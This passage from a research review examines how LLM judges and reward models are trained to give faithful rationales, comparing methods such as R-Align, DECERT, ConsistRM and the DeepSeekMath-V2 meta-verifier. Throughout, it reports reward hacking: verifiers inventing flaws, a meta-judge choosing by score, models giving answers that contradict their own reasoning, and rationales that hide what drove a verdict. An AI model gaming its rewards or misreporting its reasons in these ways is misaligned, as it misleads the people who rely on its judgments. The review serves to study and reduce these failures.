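| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 |

The outcome reward made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its reasons clearly worse. The same happened on two other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, which pairs one good answer with several bad ones, the judge's spurious correctness rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. On PPE-Preference, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, it rose from 36.9% to 45.7%.

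Lai and colleagues conclude that optimizing only for correct verdicts encourages superficial heuristics. The smaller judge's results don't really support this, since its spurious correctness changed by at most about two points on any benchmark and fell slightly on HelpSteer3.

R-Align lowered spurious correctness for both judges on all three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, it raised the larger judge's fidelity score 13.9 points above the outcome reward's but its accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the judge mostly gave better-matching reasons for about the same number of correct verdicts. Either the judge now finds the decisive difference in cases it used to get right by luck, or it makes the same choices and only explains them better. The second explanation fits the PPE-Preference results, where accuracy is 65.7% with both training methods. The first fits RewardBench 2 better, where R-Align raised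 accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0%.

### How the larger models compare

Lai and colleagues also tested the leading models of late 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The first column of figures shows accuracy on HelpSteer3, and the others show spurious correctness on each benchmark, all in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
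|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by about four points across these models, while spurious correctness varies almost sevenfold.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model do better when they reason at length before answering. GPT-5's rate on HelpSteer3, for example, falls from 20.5% to 11.7%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 does worse in its thinking mode on all three benchmarks, so the paper's claim that models do better with long reasoning doesn't hold for every model.

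The percentages also depend on the grader. Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%, while RM-NLHF, which compares reasons in a different way, reports 26%.

### Who checks the checker?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales for both training and testing. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues told it to merge the annotators' comments into one explanation and to treat their findings as true. The other datasets contain only labels, so they told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. Its instructions were "not to decide the winner yourself". If the answers did not differ materially, it had to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label.

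A reference of this kind is written to justify a given verdict. It can still be correct, since an error is easier to find when you know that the solution is wrong. This method works best when the label is reliable and the difference between the answers is objective. On its own, Gemini 3 Pro chooses the labeled answer 92.0% of the time on RewardBench 2 but only 62.7% of the time on PPE-Preference, so more than a third of the PPE-Preference references justify a verdict that Gemini did not reach when it judged the pair itself.

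The instruction about formatting makes this worse. If people chose an answer for its bulleted list and Gemini finds no better reason for the choice, the reference will cite the list as a strength. A judge that does the same will pass, even though this is the paper's own example of spurious correctness.

Gemini 3 Pro also grades the rationales on the benchmarks, where it has the lowest spurious correctness of any model. It may give better reasons than the others, or its reasons may score well because they resemble the references it wrote. Its rate is about half of GPT-5's on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 but less than a quarter of GPT-5's on PPE-Preference, where its verdicts are less accurate than those of GPT-5 or even GPT-OSS-120B. This pattern seems better explained by the resemblance than by better reasons, though three benchmarks are too few to be sure. Repeating the test with references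 and grades from another company's model would help to settle it.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict. The annotators judged whether Qwen's rationale was consistent with the reference, and Gemini's grades agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 0.90. They don't state which grade they counted as positive. If it was "Correct", and about 60% of the rationales deserved that grade, a grader that accepted every rationale would score 0.75, well below Gemini's score. But the annotators also used Gemini's reference as their standard, so the test shows that Gemini compares two explanations much as people do. It doesn't check whether the references are right, and it didn't include any that Gemini wrote from a label alone.

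Gemini was too expensive to use during training, so GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, graded the rationales instead. This was a reasonable choice even though the model's own spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 is 37.9%, because comparing a rationale with a reference is easier than writing a good one. Its grades agreed with Gemini's at F1 scores of 0.84 on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference and 0.91 on RewardBench 2, the best of the four open models that Lai and colleagues tried. The trained judges also did well when Gemini graded them, so they hadn't merely learned what GPT-OSS-120B would accept. They could still have learned to write like Gemini, which supplied the references for both graders.

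If a grader rejects good rationales, the judge learns more slowly and may avoid unusual but valid reasons, while accepting bad rationales can teach the judge to produce more of them. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports encouraging results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which graded whether rationales about images were well grounded. A majority of human raters also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that it accepted, and it was stricter than they were in 33 of their 42 disagreements. But nobody had trained the writer of those rationales to get high grades from GPT-6 Astra, and such training would reinforce the few bad rationales that it accepts.

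Lai and colleagues had already considered the objection from Sun and colleagues that a sound rationale can differ from the reference, and they consider the problem mostly theoretical. They argue that if valid alternatives were common, strong models would often fail the comparison, but these models have very low spurious correctness. This argument has some force, because the meta-judge rejects only 3.4% of GPT-5's rationales for correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 and so can't be wrongly rejecting more than that. On HelpSteer3, the limit is 11.7%. Neither limit applies to weaker judges. The meta-judge rejects their rationales much more often, and some of those it rejects could give valid reasons that stronger models seldom mention.

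Lai and colleagues also infer from the agreement between strong models that the reasons are fairly objective. That inference is weaker because models can share habits. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), several language models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They largely agreed on which settings produced better reasoning, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of three human annotators (0.16 to 0.33). The paper attributes this to a pattern that the models share. Noise in the human scores may explain part of the weak correlation, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another on how comprehensive the reasoning was.

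### Are the faults real?

A meta-judge can also compare the rationale with the answer itself. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes MetaCritique, which checks a critique against both the answer and a reference critique. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits the critique under review into single claims. Precision is the share of these claims that are true. Recall is the share of the reference critique's claims that the critique under review covers. If three of a critique's four claims are true and it covers two of the reference critique's seven, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.29, which gives an F1 score of 0.41.

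GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators on 85 to 89% of individual claims, about as often as another person did on a sample. Its accuracy in checking facts fell to between 81 and 86% when it didn't write a reference answer first. Recall has the same weakness as R-Align's references, since it is measured against a model's critique as if that critique listed everything that matters. Human critiques averaged about three claims and GPT-4's averaged seven, so a short human critique that named the one important fault would have low recall.

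In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use no reference critique and check only whether the flaws the judge lists are real. Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws, and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The outcome reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between this score and an expert's. They noticed that a verifier could get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

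They therefore had mathematicians grade a sample of the verifier's analyses, and used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. It checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score, and it grades the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's new reward is the product of the outcome reward and this grade, provided that the output has the right format. Here is how it works for a proof with one minor error, which deserves a score of 0.5:

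| What the verifier writes | Outcome reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, names the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, names the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0.5, names only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, names no errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A verifier that can't find the error now earns more reward by reporting no errors than by inventing one. The last row follows from the meta-verifier's prompt, under which an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. The outcome reward is supposed to deal with such omissions, but it does so only partly, because a verifier that finds one of three real errors can still get the full reward if that error is enough to justify the right score.

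With the new reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. Shao and colleagues call the resulting verifier more faithful, meaning that the flaws it reports exist. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the improvement, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning its preferences. However, the meta-verifier was trained on experts' grades of actual analyses, unlike R-Align's meta-judge. *Counsel* (2026) provides similar training data outside mathematics, consisting of human grades of the critiques that judges wrote about AI agents' work.

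The checks later produced labels as well. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. It depends on the fact that people can usually settle whether a proof is missing a step. Conversations mostly raise questions that are harder to settle, such as whether a reply to an upset user is too cold.

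A meta-judge needs to check that the faults cited in a rationale exist, as well as that the verdict follows from them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, used a separate model to work out which verdict each rationale implied. When judges disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of their rationales implied the judge's own verdict. A meta-judge that checked only whether the rationale and verdict agreed would pass most of these.

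### A model that grades itself

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta and two American universities tried to do without references or expert grades. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts, scored its own answers out of five with reasons, and then judged those judgments. As this "meta-judge", it read the scoring guide and two of its judgments of the same answer, and chose the more accurate one. The researchers used the chosen and rejected judgments as pairs for DPO.

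The meta-judge soon came to use a judgment's score as a shortcut. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 over two rounds, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favored whichever judgment it read first, even though the researchers presented each pair in both orders and adjusted for the bias. They trained the model on judgments in only two of the four rounds.

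The model's answers still improved, and its verdicts agreed with GPT-4's more often than those of a model trained without the meta-judge. Its agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but the gain didn't last into the later rounds. The training went wrong because the meta-judge had the same problem as the judge. It could choose a judgment by its score and ignore the reasons, and nothing outside the model was there to correct it.

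### Grading a critique by the revision

A second model can also grade a critique by looking at the revision it leads to. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train a critic that comments on a piece of writing but doesn't choose between answers. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and another model, the actor, revises the draft according to each one. GPT-OSS-120B then reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward.

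Kim and colleagues compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards, one for critiques that read well on their own and one for better revisions, whether or not the critique caused the improvement. On WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100, the actor's revisions improved on its drafts by 1.90 points with the critic rewarded for good-looking critiques, 2.11 with the critic rewarded for better revisions, and 2.78 with the critic trained on TAIScore. In a separate test without training, the grader rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but the actor's revisions were hardly better on average, which suggests that a grader's rating is a poor guide to how much a critique will help.

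The method still relies on a grader to decide why a revision improved. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the revisions for 200 prompts. It picked the same best critique out of four as GPT-OSS-120B for 89.5% of the prompts, and the two models agreed on 77.9% of the individual comparisons that weren't ties.

### What the graders can detect

| Grader | What it reads besides the rationale or critique | What it can detect |
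|---|---|---|
| R-Align's meta-judge | Both answers and a reference rationale | Reference agreement, and some false claims |
| MetaCritique | The question, the answer, a reference answer and a reference critique | Reference agreement, and whether the claims are true |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier | The problem, the proof and the scoring rules | Textual support, except for omissions |
| The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The prompt, the answer, the scoring guide and a rival judgment | Textual support in principle, but after training mostly which score is higher |
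| TAIScore | The task, the draft and the revision | Whether the criticism is valid and the actor used it |

None of them can detect causal dependence or faithfulness, because reading alone doesn't reveal either. Kim and colleagues come closest, with a control experiment in which they gave the actor critiques that the trained critic had written about *other* drafts. The gain fell from 2.78 points to 0.55, less than the 0.97 that the actor achieved with no critique, so the content of the critique did affect the actor's performance.

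A test of causal dependence needs this kind of intervention, but this one concerns the actor's revision, not a judge's verdict. A critic could judge a story poor because of its layout but write a sensible note about the plot. The actor would then improve the plot, and the critic would be rewarded.

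## Can a mismatch between rationale and verdict be penalized without reference reasons?

The simplest way to catch a mismatch is to ask another model whether the rationale supports the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does this for models that decide whether code meets its requirements. GPT-4o labels the explanation and the decision "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear", regardless of whether the code is correct. Praise for the code followed by a verdict of "no" is a contradiction. This check needs no reference reasons, but a rationale that cites invented faults will pass if those faults support the verdict.

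DECERT, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, also checks whether a rationale's argument is true and covers what matters. It treats the rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify the verdict by itself, and so rewards textual support in the sense used earlier. Training requires a human preference label for each pair but no explanation of that preference.

### From a rationale to linked claims

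The judge's output has a fixed format. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, it includes observations about both answers, the winner, and the reason for that choice. The verdict comes last. DECERT turns this text into a graph that links each claim to the claims it is based on, without adding reasons missing from the text.

One of Sun and colleagues' examples asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. A rationale might be that B divides by 3,600, so its result is wrong, and A therefore wins on correctness.

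*Soundness* measures whether such claims hold up. A verifier model rates each claim from 0 to 1 on whether the evidence supports it and on whether it follows from the claims beneath it, and DECERT multiplies the two ratings. It then lowers each claim to the level of the weakest claim it rests on, so a conclusion can't be more reliable than its premises. Each criterion gets the value of its weakest claim, $s_k$, and the soundness score is

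$$S_{\text{snd}}=\prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}.$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If the weakest claim about correctness has a value of 0.5 and everything else is perfect, soundness is 0.5^0.40, or 0.76. The same weakness in a claim about clarity gives 0.90. Since any extra claim could be the weakest, soundness alone would favor a judge that makes very few claims.

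*Coverage* creates the opposite incentive. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and the answers, but not the rationale, and lists up to six issues that should affect the comparison, each with an importance from 1 to 3. DECERT matches each issue to at most one claim and gives full, half or no credit, multiplied by the claim's validity. For example, if three issues have importances of 3, 2 and 1, a rationale with valid claims that earn full, half and no credit respectively scores (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

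The list of issues is a kind of reference, even though Sun and colleagues describe their method as free of reference explanations. It has one advantage over the references Lai and colleagues used for R-Align, because GPT-4o-mini writes the list without seeing the label and so can't make up reasons to fit it. But its lists are poor, with a recall of 0.29 and a precision of 0.32 on 500 human-annotated examples. GPT-4o's recall was hardly better, at 0.30. A judge can therefore lose credit for omitting something trivial, and gets none for an important point that isn't on the list.

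### Does the verdict follow?

*Decision support* deals directly with mismatches. Write $d_k$ for the result on criterion $k$, where 1 means that A wins, −1 that B wins and 0 that they tie. If the rationale establishes a result, $d_k$ is fixed. If it doesn't, $d_k$ could be anything from −1 to 1. DECERT assumes the values that are worst for the judge's verdict $v$, which is 1 for A and −1 for B:

$$B=\min_{d}\; v\sum_k\omega_k d_k,\qquad S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+B}{2}.$$

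Suppose the judge picks A and verifies in its rationale only that A wins on correctness and B wins on clarity. The unverified criteria, instructions and completeness, then count as wins for B, so the worst-case support for A is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.20, and the score is 0.40. If the judge also verifies in its rationale that A wins on instructions, the 0.25 becomes positive, which raises the support to 0.30 and the score to 0.65.

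| What the rationale verifies | Worst-case support for A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A wins on correctness | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A wins on correctness, B on clarity | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A wins on correctness, B on clarity, tie on instructions | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| A wins on correctness and instructions, B on clarity | 0.30 | 0.65 |

DECERT counts a missing comparison against the verdict because that comparison might have favored the other answer. If the rationale doesn't cover instructions or completeness, B could be better on both and deserve to win overall. If the rationale explicitly states a tie on a criterion and the tie is verified, B can't be better on that criterion. If DECERT instead dropped the missing criteria and rescaled the rest, a judge could get a perfect score by discussing only the criteria on which its chosen answer wins.

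The first two rows of the table have the same score, so admitting that B is clearer costs the judge nothing compared with not mentioning clarity. It would do better still to call clarity a tie, and only the soundness check discourages it from doing so falsely. (The judge's prompt also allows it to omit a criterion that doesn't distinguish the answers, which seems unfair when the formula penalizes the omission.)

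DECERT combines the three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so one very low score lowers the total even when the others are high. In the example about light, two judgments correctly pick A. The first names the conversion error and scores 0.94 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and decision support, for a total of 0.98. The second calls B's five minutes "factually correct" and prefers A mainly for its presentation. It scores 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage, which brings its total down to 0.49. It still scores 1 for decision support because everything it concludes about the criteria favors A, so a check for contradictions alone would have passed it as well as the first.

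Sun and colleagues also tampered with 2,000 judgments to find out which problems each score detects. These are the percentages of changes that lowered a score by more than 0.05:

| Change to the judgment | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Missing key reasons | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

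A blatant mismatch, where the rationale argues for A and the verdict is B, is easy to detect without reference reasons, but omissions are harder. Adding a *true* advantage of the losing answer also lowered the combined score in 16.5% of cases, so a judge is sometimes penalized for being candid.

### Pairs of judgments that agree on the winner

For each training example, Sun and colleagues collected three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked them by a total that combines the correctness of the verdict, $O$ (1 or 0), with the quality of the rationale, $Q$:

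$$\frac{O+0.5\,Q}{1.5}.$$

A correct judgment always scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a wrong judgment never outranks a correct one, however good its rationale. When the eight verdicts include both correct and wrong ones, the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments form a pair for DPO.

When all eight verdicts are correct, an outcome reward provides no training signal, so DECERT pairs the best and worst rationales if their quality differs by more than 0.25. The two judgments about light differ by 0.49, enough to form a pair. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs are of this kind. If all eight verdicts are wrong, DECERT discards the example.

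The rationales are scored before training, so the judge can't learn new ways to exploit the scorers during training, as RM-NLHF's judge did by repeating its criticisms. It can still learn other features that distinguish high-scoring rationales from low-scoring ones. If GPT-4o's rationales usually score higher, for example, the judge will partly learn to write like GPT-4o.

### What the training changed

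Sun and colleagues compared DECERT with training on the same data using pairs based only on whether the verdict was correct. The RM-Bench column shows accuracy. The JudgeBench column counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the right answer whichever answer is shown first. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
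| Llama-3.1-8B, DECERT | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DECERT | 76.2 | 52.0 |

The paper compares DECERT with the models before any training on HelpSteer3. Llama's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% and Qwen's from 65.2% to 71.5%. Accuracy in both orders rose more, from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen. The paper credits the gain in robustness to rationale supervision alone, but the training also used human labels, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

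The same-verdict pairs seem to matter. Adding them to outcome-only training raised accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, though some of the gain may come from having 3,000 more training examples. When Sun and colleagues replaced the geometric mean of the three scores with an ordinary average, the RM-Bench figure was 43.0%, lower than with no same-verdict pairs. That is harder to explain, because the two averages detect tampering at similar rates (86.5% and 89.5% for invented evidence). Either the choice of pairs matters a great deal, or results vary a lot between training runs.

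The rationales improved on measures other than DECERT's own. Agreement with human reasons, measured much as in RationaleRM, rose from 0.21 before training to 0.22 without the same-verdict pairs and 0.26 with them. The training used no human reasons. Non sequiturs, where a conclusion doesn't follow from what precedes it, fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Vague claims that an answer is correct, made without evidence, fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

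### What happens when the evidence changes

A rationale without such flaws could still be boilerplate that the judge writes about most answers. To test for this, Sun and colleagues made a small edit to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. In the example about light, the edit could correct B's conversion. They then checked whether the rationale updated its assessment of that issue and whether it repeated a claim that the edit had made false.

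| Judge | Updates its assessment | Repeats an outdated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, without DECERT | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama, with DECERT | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen, without DECERT | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen, with DECERT | 93.4% | 7.3% |

Qwen's first two figures add up to 117.7%. If both cover the same pairs, at least 17.7% of its rationales took account of the edit but also repeated the outdated claim. DECERT nearly eliminated this overlap, or at least the figures with DECERT no longer imply one.

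The edit test establishes that the rationale tracks the evidence, which is the arrow from the answers to the rationale in the first section's causal diagram. It doesn't test the arrow from the rationale to the verdict, because neither measure involves the verdict. A judge that always picks the answer with bullet points could therefore pass the test perfectly. If someone corrects an error in the other answer, the judge can stop mentioning that error, find a different fault, and still pick the answer with bullet points.

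Sun and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the rationales reflect the model's "latent decision process", which would require tests of what happens inside the judge. Their scores wouldn't reveal a rationalization either, and the passage about empathy in the first section's example would probably score well.

A critique can support a verdict without having caused it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had judges write their critiques either before or after their verdicts, and used GPT-OSS-120B to check whether each critique supported its verdict. The critiques written afterwards did better in seven of eight settings, even though they can't have caused the verdicts. It is easier to write a coherent case for a verdict you already know. DECERT's judges write their reasons first, but the fall in non sequiturs could still come from the judges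 getting better at anticipating their verdicts and arguing for them.

### Learning from its own agreement

A judge's own outputs can also supply a training signal. Two ACL 2026 papers, both with authors at Baidu, do this in different ways.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human label with one computed from the judge's own verdicts. The judge writes eight judgments of each pair, and each verdict counts as +1 for A or −1 for B. ConsistRM adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum is the new label. Suppose five of the eight judgments now favor B, an average of −0.25, but three of the four earlier labels were A, an average of +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label is A. Each judgment then gets +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, none of the judgments gets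 a reward.

The rationale reward is a bonus of 0.1 for judgments that match the label and whose critiques most resemble the other seven. A separate model turns each critique into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and ConsistRM compares the lists. This comparison doesn't check whether a critique is true or supports the verdict. If one critique mentions the conversion error in the example about light and seven praise A's layout, the bonus goes to praise for the layout.

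GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a bonus of 0.1 on top of a reward of 1 can have a large effect. If all eight verdicts match the label and four critiques receive the bonus, the rewards of 1.1 and 1.0 become +1 and −1. For that pair, the judge learns only from each critique's similarity to the others.

ConsistRM still raised Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% after training on human labels. Without the similarity bonus, the average was 72.2%. The claim that ConsistRM required no human annotation is a little too strong, since Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove examples that the judge always got right.

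*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to compare two of its own analyses of the same pair of answers. In every training example, one analysis led to the correct verdict and the other to the wrong one, and the judge learns to prefer the first. ReflectRM therefore needs human labels, and unlike DECERT, it never trains on two analyses with the same verdict. The judge can succeed by working out which answer is better and choosing the analysis that favors it. Qin and colleagues suggest that these comparisons reduce the risk of rewarding after-the-fact rationalizations. It's hard to see how, because a rationalization of the right verdict is still preferred to any analysis that reached the wrong one.

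The paper's case study illustrates the problem with a user who asks for brief replies. The first answer agrees in one sentence, and the second agrees and adds, "How can I assist you today?" One analysis ranks the first answer higher because the added question is unnecessary, and another ranks the second higher because it is more engaging. The label favors the second answer, so the paper treats the first analysis as an oversight, though it seems a reasonable reading of the request.

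To judge a new pair, ReflectRM writes eight analyses, compares the one it wrote most confidently with each of the other seven, and takes a vote among those that win. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 76.4% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for a judge given ordinary outcome training. Giving that judge 15 votes, which takes about as much computation, raised its accuracy only to 73.6%. Over five benchmarks, ReflectRM's accuracy in both orders was 64.5%, up from 54.3% before training.

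Qin and colleagues also controlled for the amount of training data, which would have been useful in testing DECERT's same-verdict pairs. On two benchmarks, adding about 3,400 comparisons of analyses to the training data raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.3%. Adding as many ordinary examples raised it to 79.1%, so more than half of the gain came simply from more data.

### Consistently wrong

A reward for agreement can be just as high for a judge that is consistently wrong as for one that is consistently right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that rewarding the majority answer pushes a model toward certainty in whichever answer it already gives the highest probability, even if that answer is wrong.

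Judges that choose between two answers are more vulnerable to this than models that solve math problems. Wrong solutions to a math problem are often all different, so the right one can win the vote with 40% support, whereas wrong verdicts on a pair are all the same. If a judge is right 40% of the time on a difficult pair, the majority of eight independent votes will be wrong 59% of the time and right only 17% of the time, and the rest will be ties.

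Rewarding a problem-solving model for giving consistent answers can reduce its accuracy and make its final answers contradict its reasoning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training on majority votes drove the reward up while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a physics problem. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. A judge could similarly be consistent by always picking whichever answer comes first, regardless of its rationale.

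Such a collapse isn't inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes stand in for verified answers, but considers it unsettled when training without labels works. ConsistRM didn't collapse in its four passes through the data. Its label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5%, and removing the wrong labels from training barely changed the result.

The record of earlier labels seems to protect ConsistRM. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 70.4%, slightly below where it started. But the record also makes early mistakes hard to undo. If every earlier label for a pair is wrong, even a unanimous vote for the right answer only cancels them out, and the judge gets no reward in that round. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) studies this kind of lock-in for majority votes without such a record. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*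 (2026) points out that safeguards of this type still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

Checking for consistency catches some errors but misses many. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each finance question. Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third, but the kept answers still included 60% of all wrong answers. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

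DECERT's results on HelpSteer3 include an example of this, even though human labels anchored its training. After training, Qwen3-8B picked the same answer in both orders on 81.4% of pairs, up from 67.9%, and the correct answer in both orders on 62.9%, up from 53.6%. The difference, which is the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders, rose from 14.3% to 18.5%. Almost a third of Qwen's gain in consistency therefore came from repeating the same mistake. For Llama, the share of pairs wrong in both orders fell slightly, from 16.0% to 14.2%.

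## Does training a judge to ignore biasing cues make its rationales faithful?

If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, their order influenced the verdict. A rationale that discusses only accuracy leaves this out, so it isn't faithful. A developer could train the judge to mention the order, or train it until the order no longer affects the verdict and the rationale doesn't need to mention it. The same choice comes up with other *cues*, which are features such as length, style or a label naming the source that can sway a verdict but usually shouldn't.

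Removing a cue's influence helps because a reader who finds no mention of the order of the responses in a rationale will assume that order didn't affect the verdict, and the training makes that assumption true. But everything the judge writes about accuracy may be just as unreliable as before.

### Invariant verdicts and invariant rationales

Tapwal and colleagues, who found their probability condition for faithfulness impractical to verify, test for *cue invariance* instead. Write $c$ for the cue and keep the earlier symbols for the input ($q$), the verdict ($v$) and the rationale ($r$). The verdict is cue-invariant if

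$$\Pr(v\mid q,c)=\Pr(v\mid q).$$

If a label saying "written by a human" raises the chance that a judge picks answer A from 60% to 80%, the judge fails this condition. The rationale is cue-invariant if

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(r)\mid q,c]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(r)\mid q],$$

where $\phi(r)$ is something measurable about the rationale, such as how often it calls an answer "natural". A judge that picks A either way, but calls it natural only when it sees the label, has an invariant verdict and a rationale that isn't.

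Training only for an invariant rationale would be a mistake. Let $\phi(r)$ be 1 if the rationale mentions the label and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that never mentions labels satisfies the invariance condition, even if labels decide all its verdicts. Training that changes the rationales faster than the verdicts therefore teaches the judge to produce rationales that omit what influences its verdicts.

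### What labels did to five judges

Tapwal and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label of an older, extractive method. (For the paraphrases, "truth" is only a name, since a language model wrote both.)
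- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** badges that look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise its verdict.

With an ordinary prompt, the judges never declared a tie. These are the numbers of pairs, out of 1,000, in which they picked summary 1:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
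| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labels affect every judge's verdicts, but no judge simply follows them. A judge that favored the "LLM" label would switch to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, and no judge switched in most pairs. Adding any labels moved the verdicts by 26 to 49 percentage points, while swapping the labels moved them by at most 20. The paper calls the anchoring in the Flip results negligible in one place and strong in another, and neither description explains why summary 1 gained in both conditions.

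Reveal-After has a similar problem as evidence that the labels drive the verdicts, because some of the revisions probably came from the invitation to reconsider. The judges revised between 76% and 85% of their verdicts once they saw the correct labels. Mistral-7B revised 76% of its verdicts even though it picked summary 1 every time under both Truth and Flip.

The paper's most relevant finding for faithfulness is that rationales change even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge reached the same verdict with and without labels, turned both rationales into vectors, and measured the distance between them as

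$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos}{2},$$

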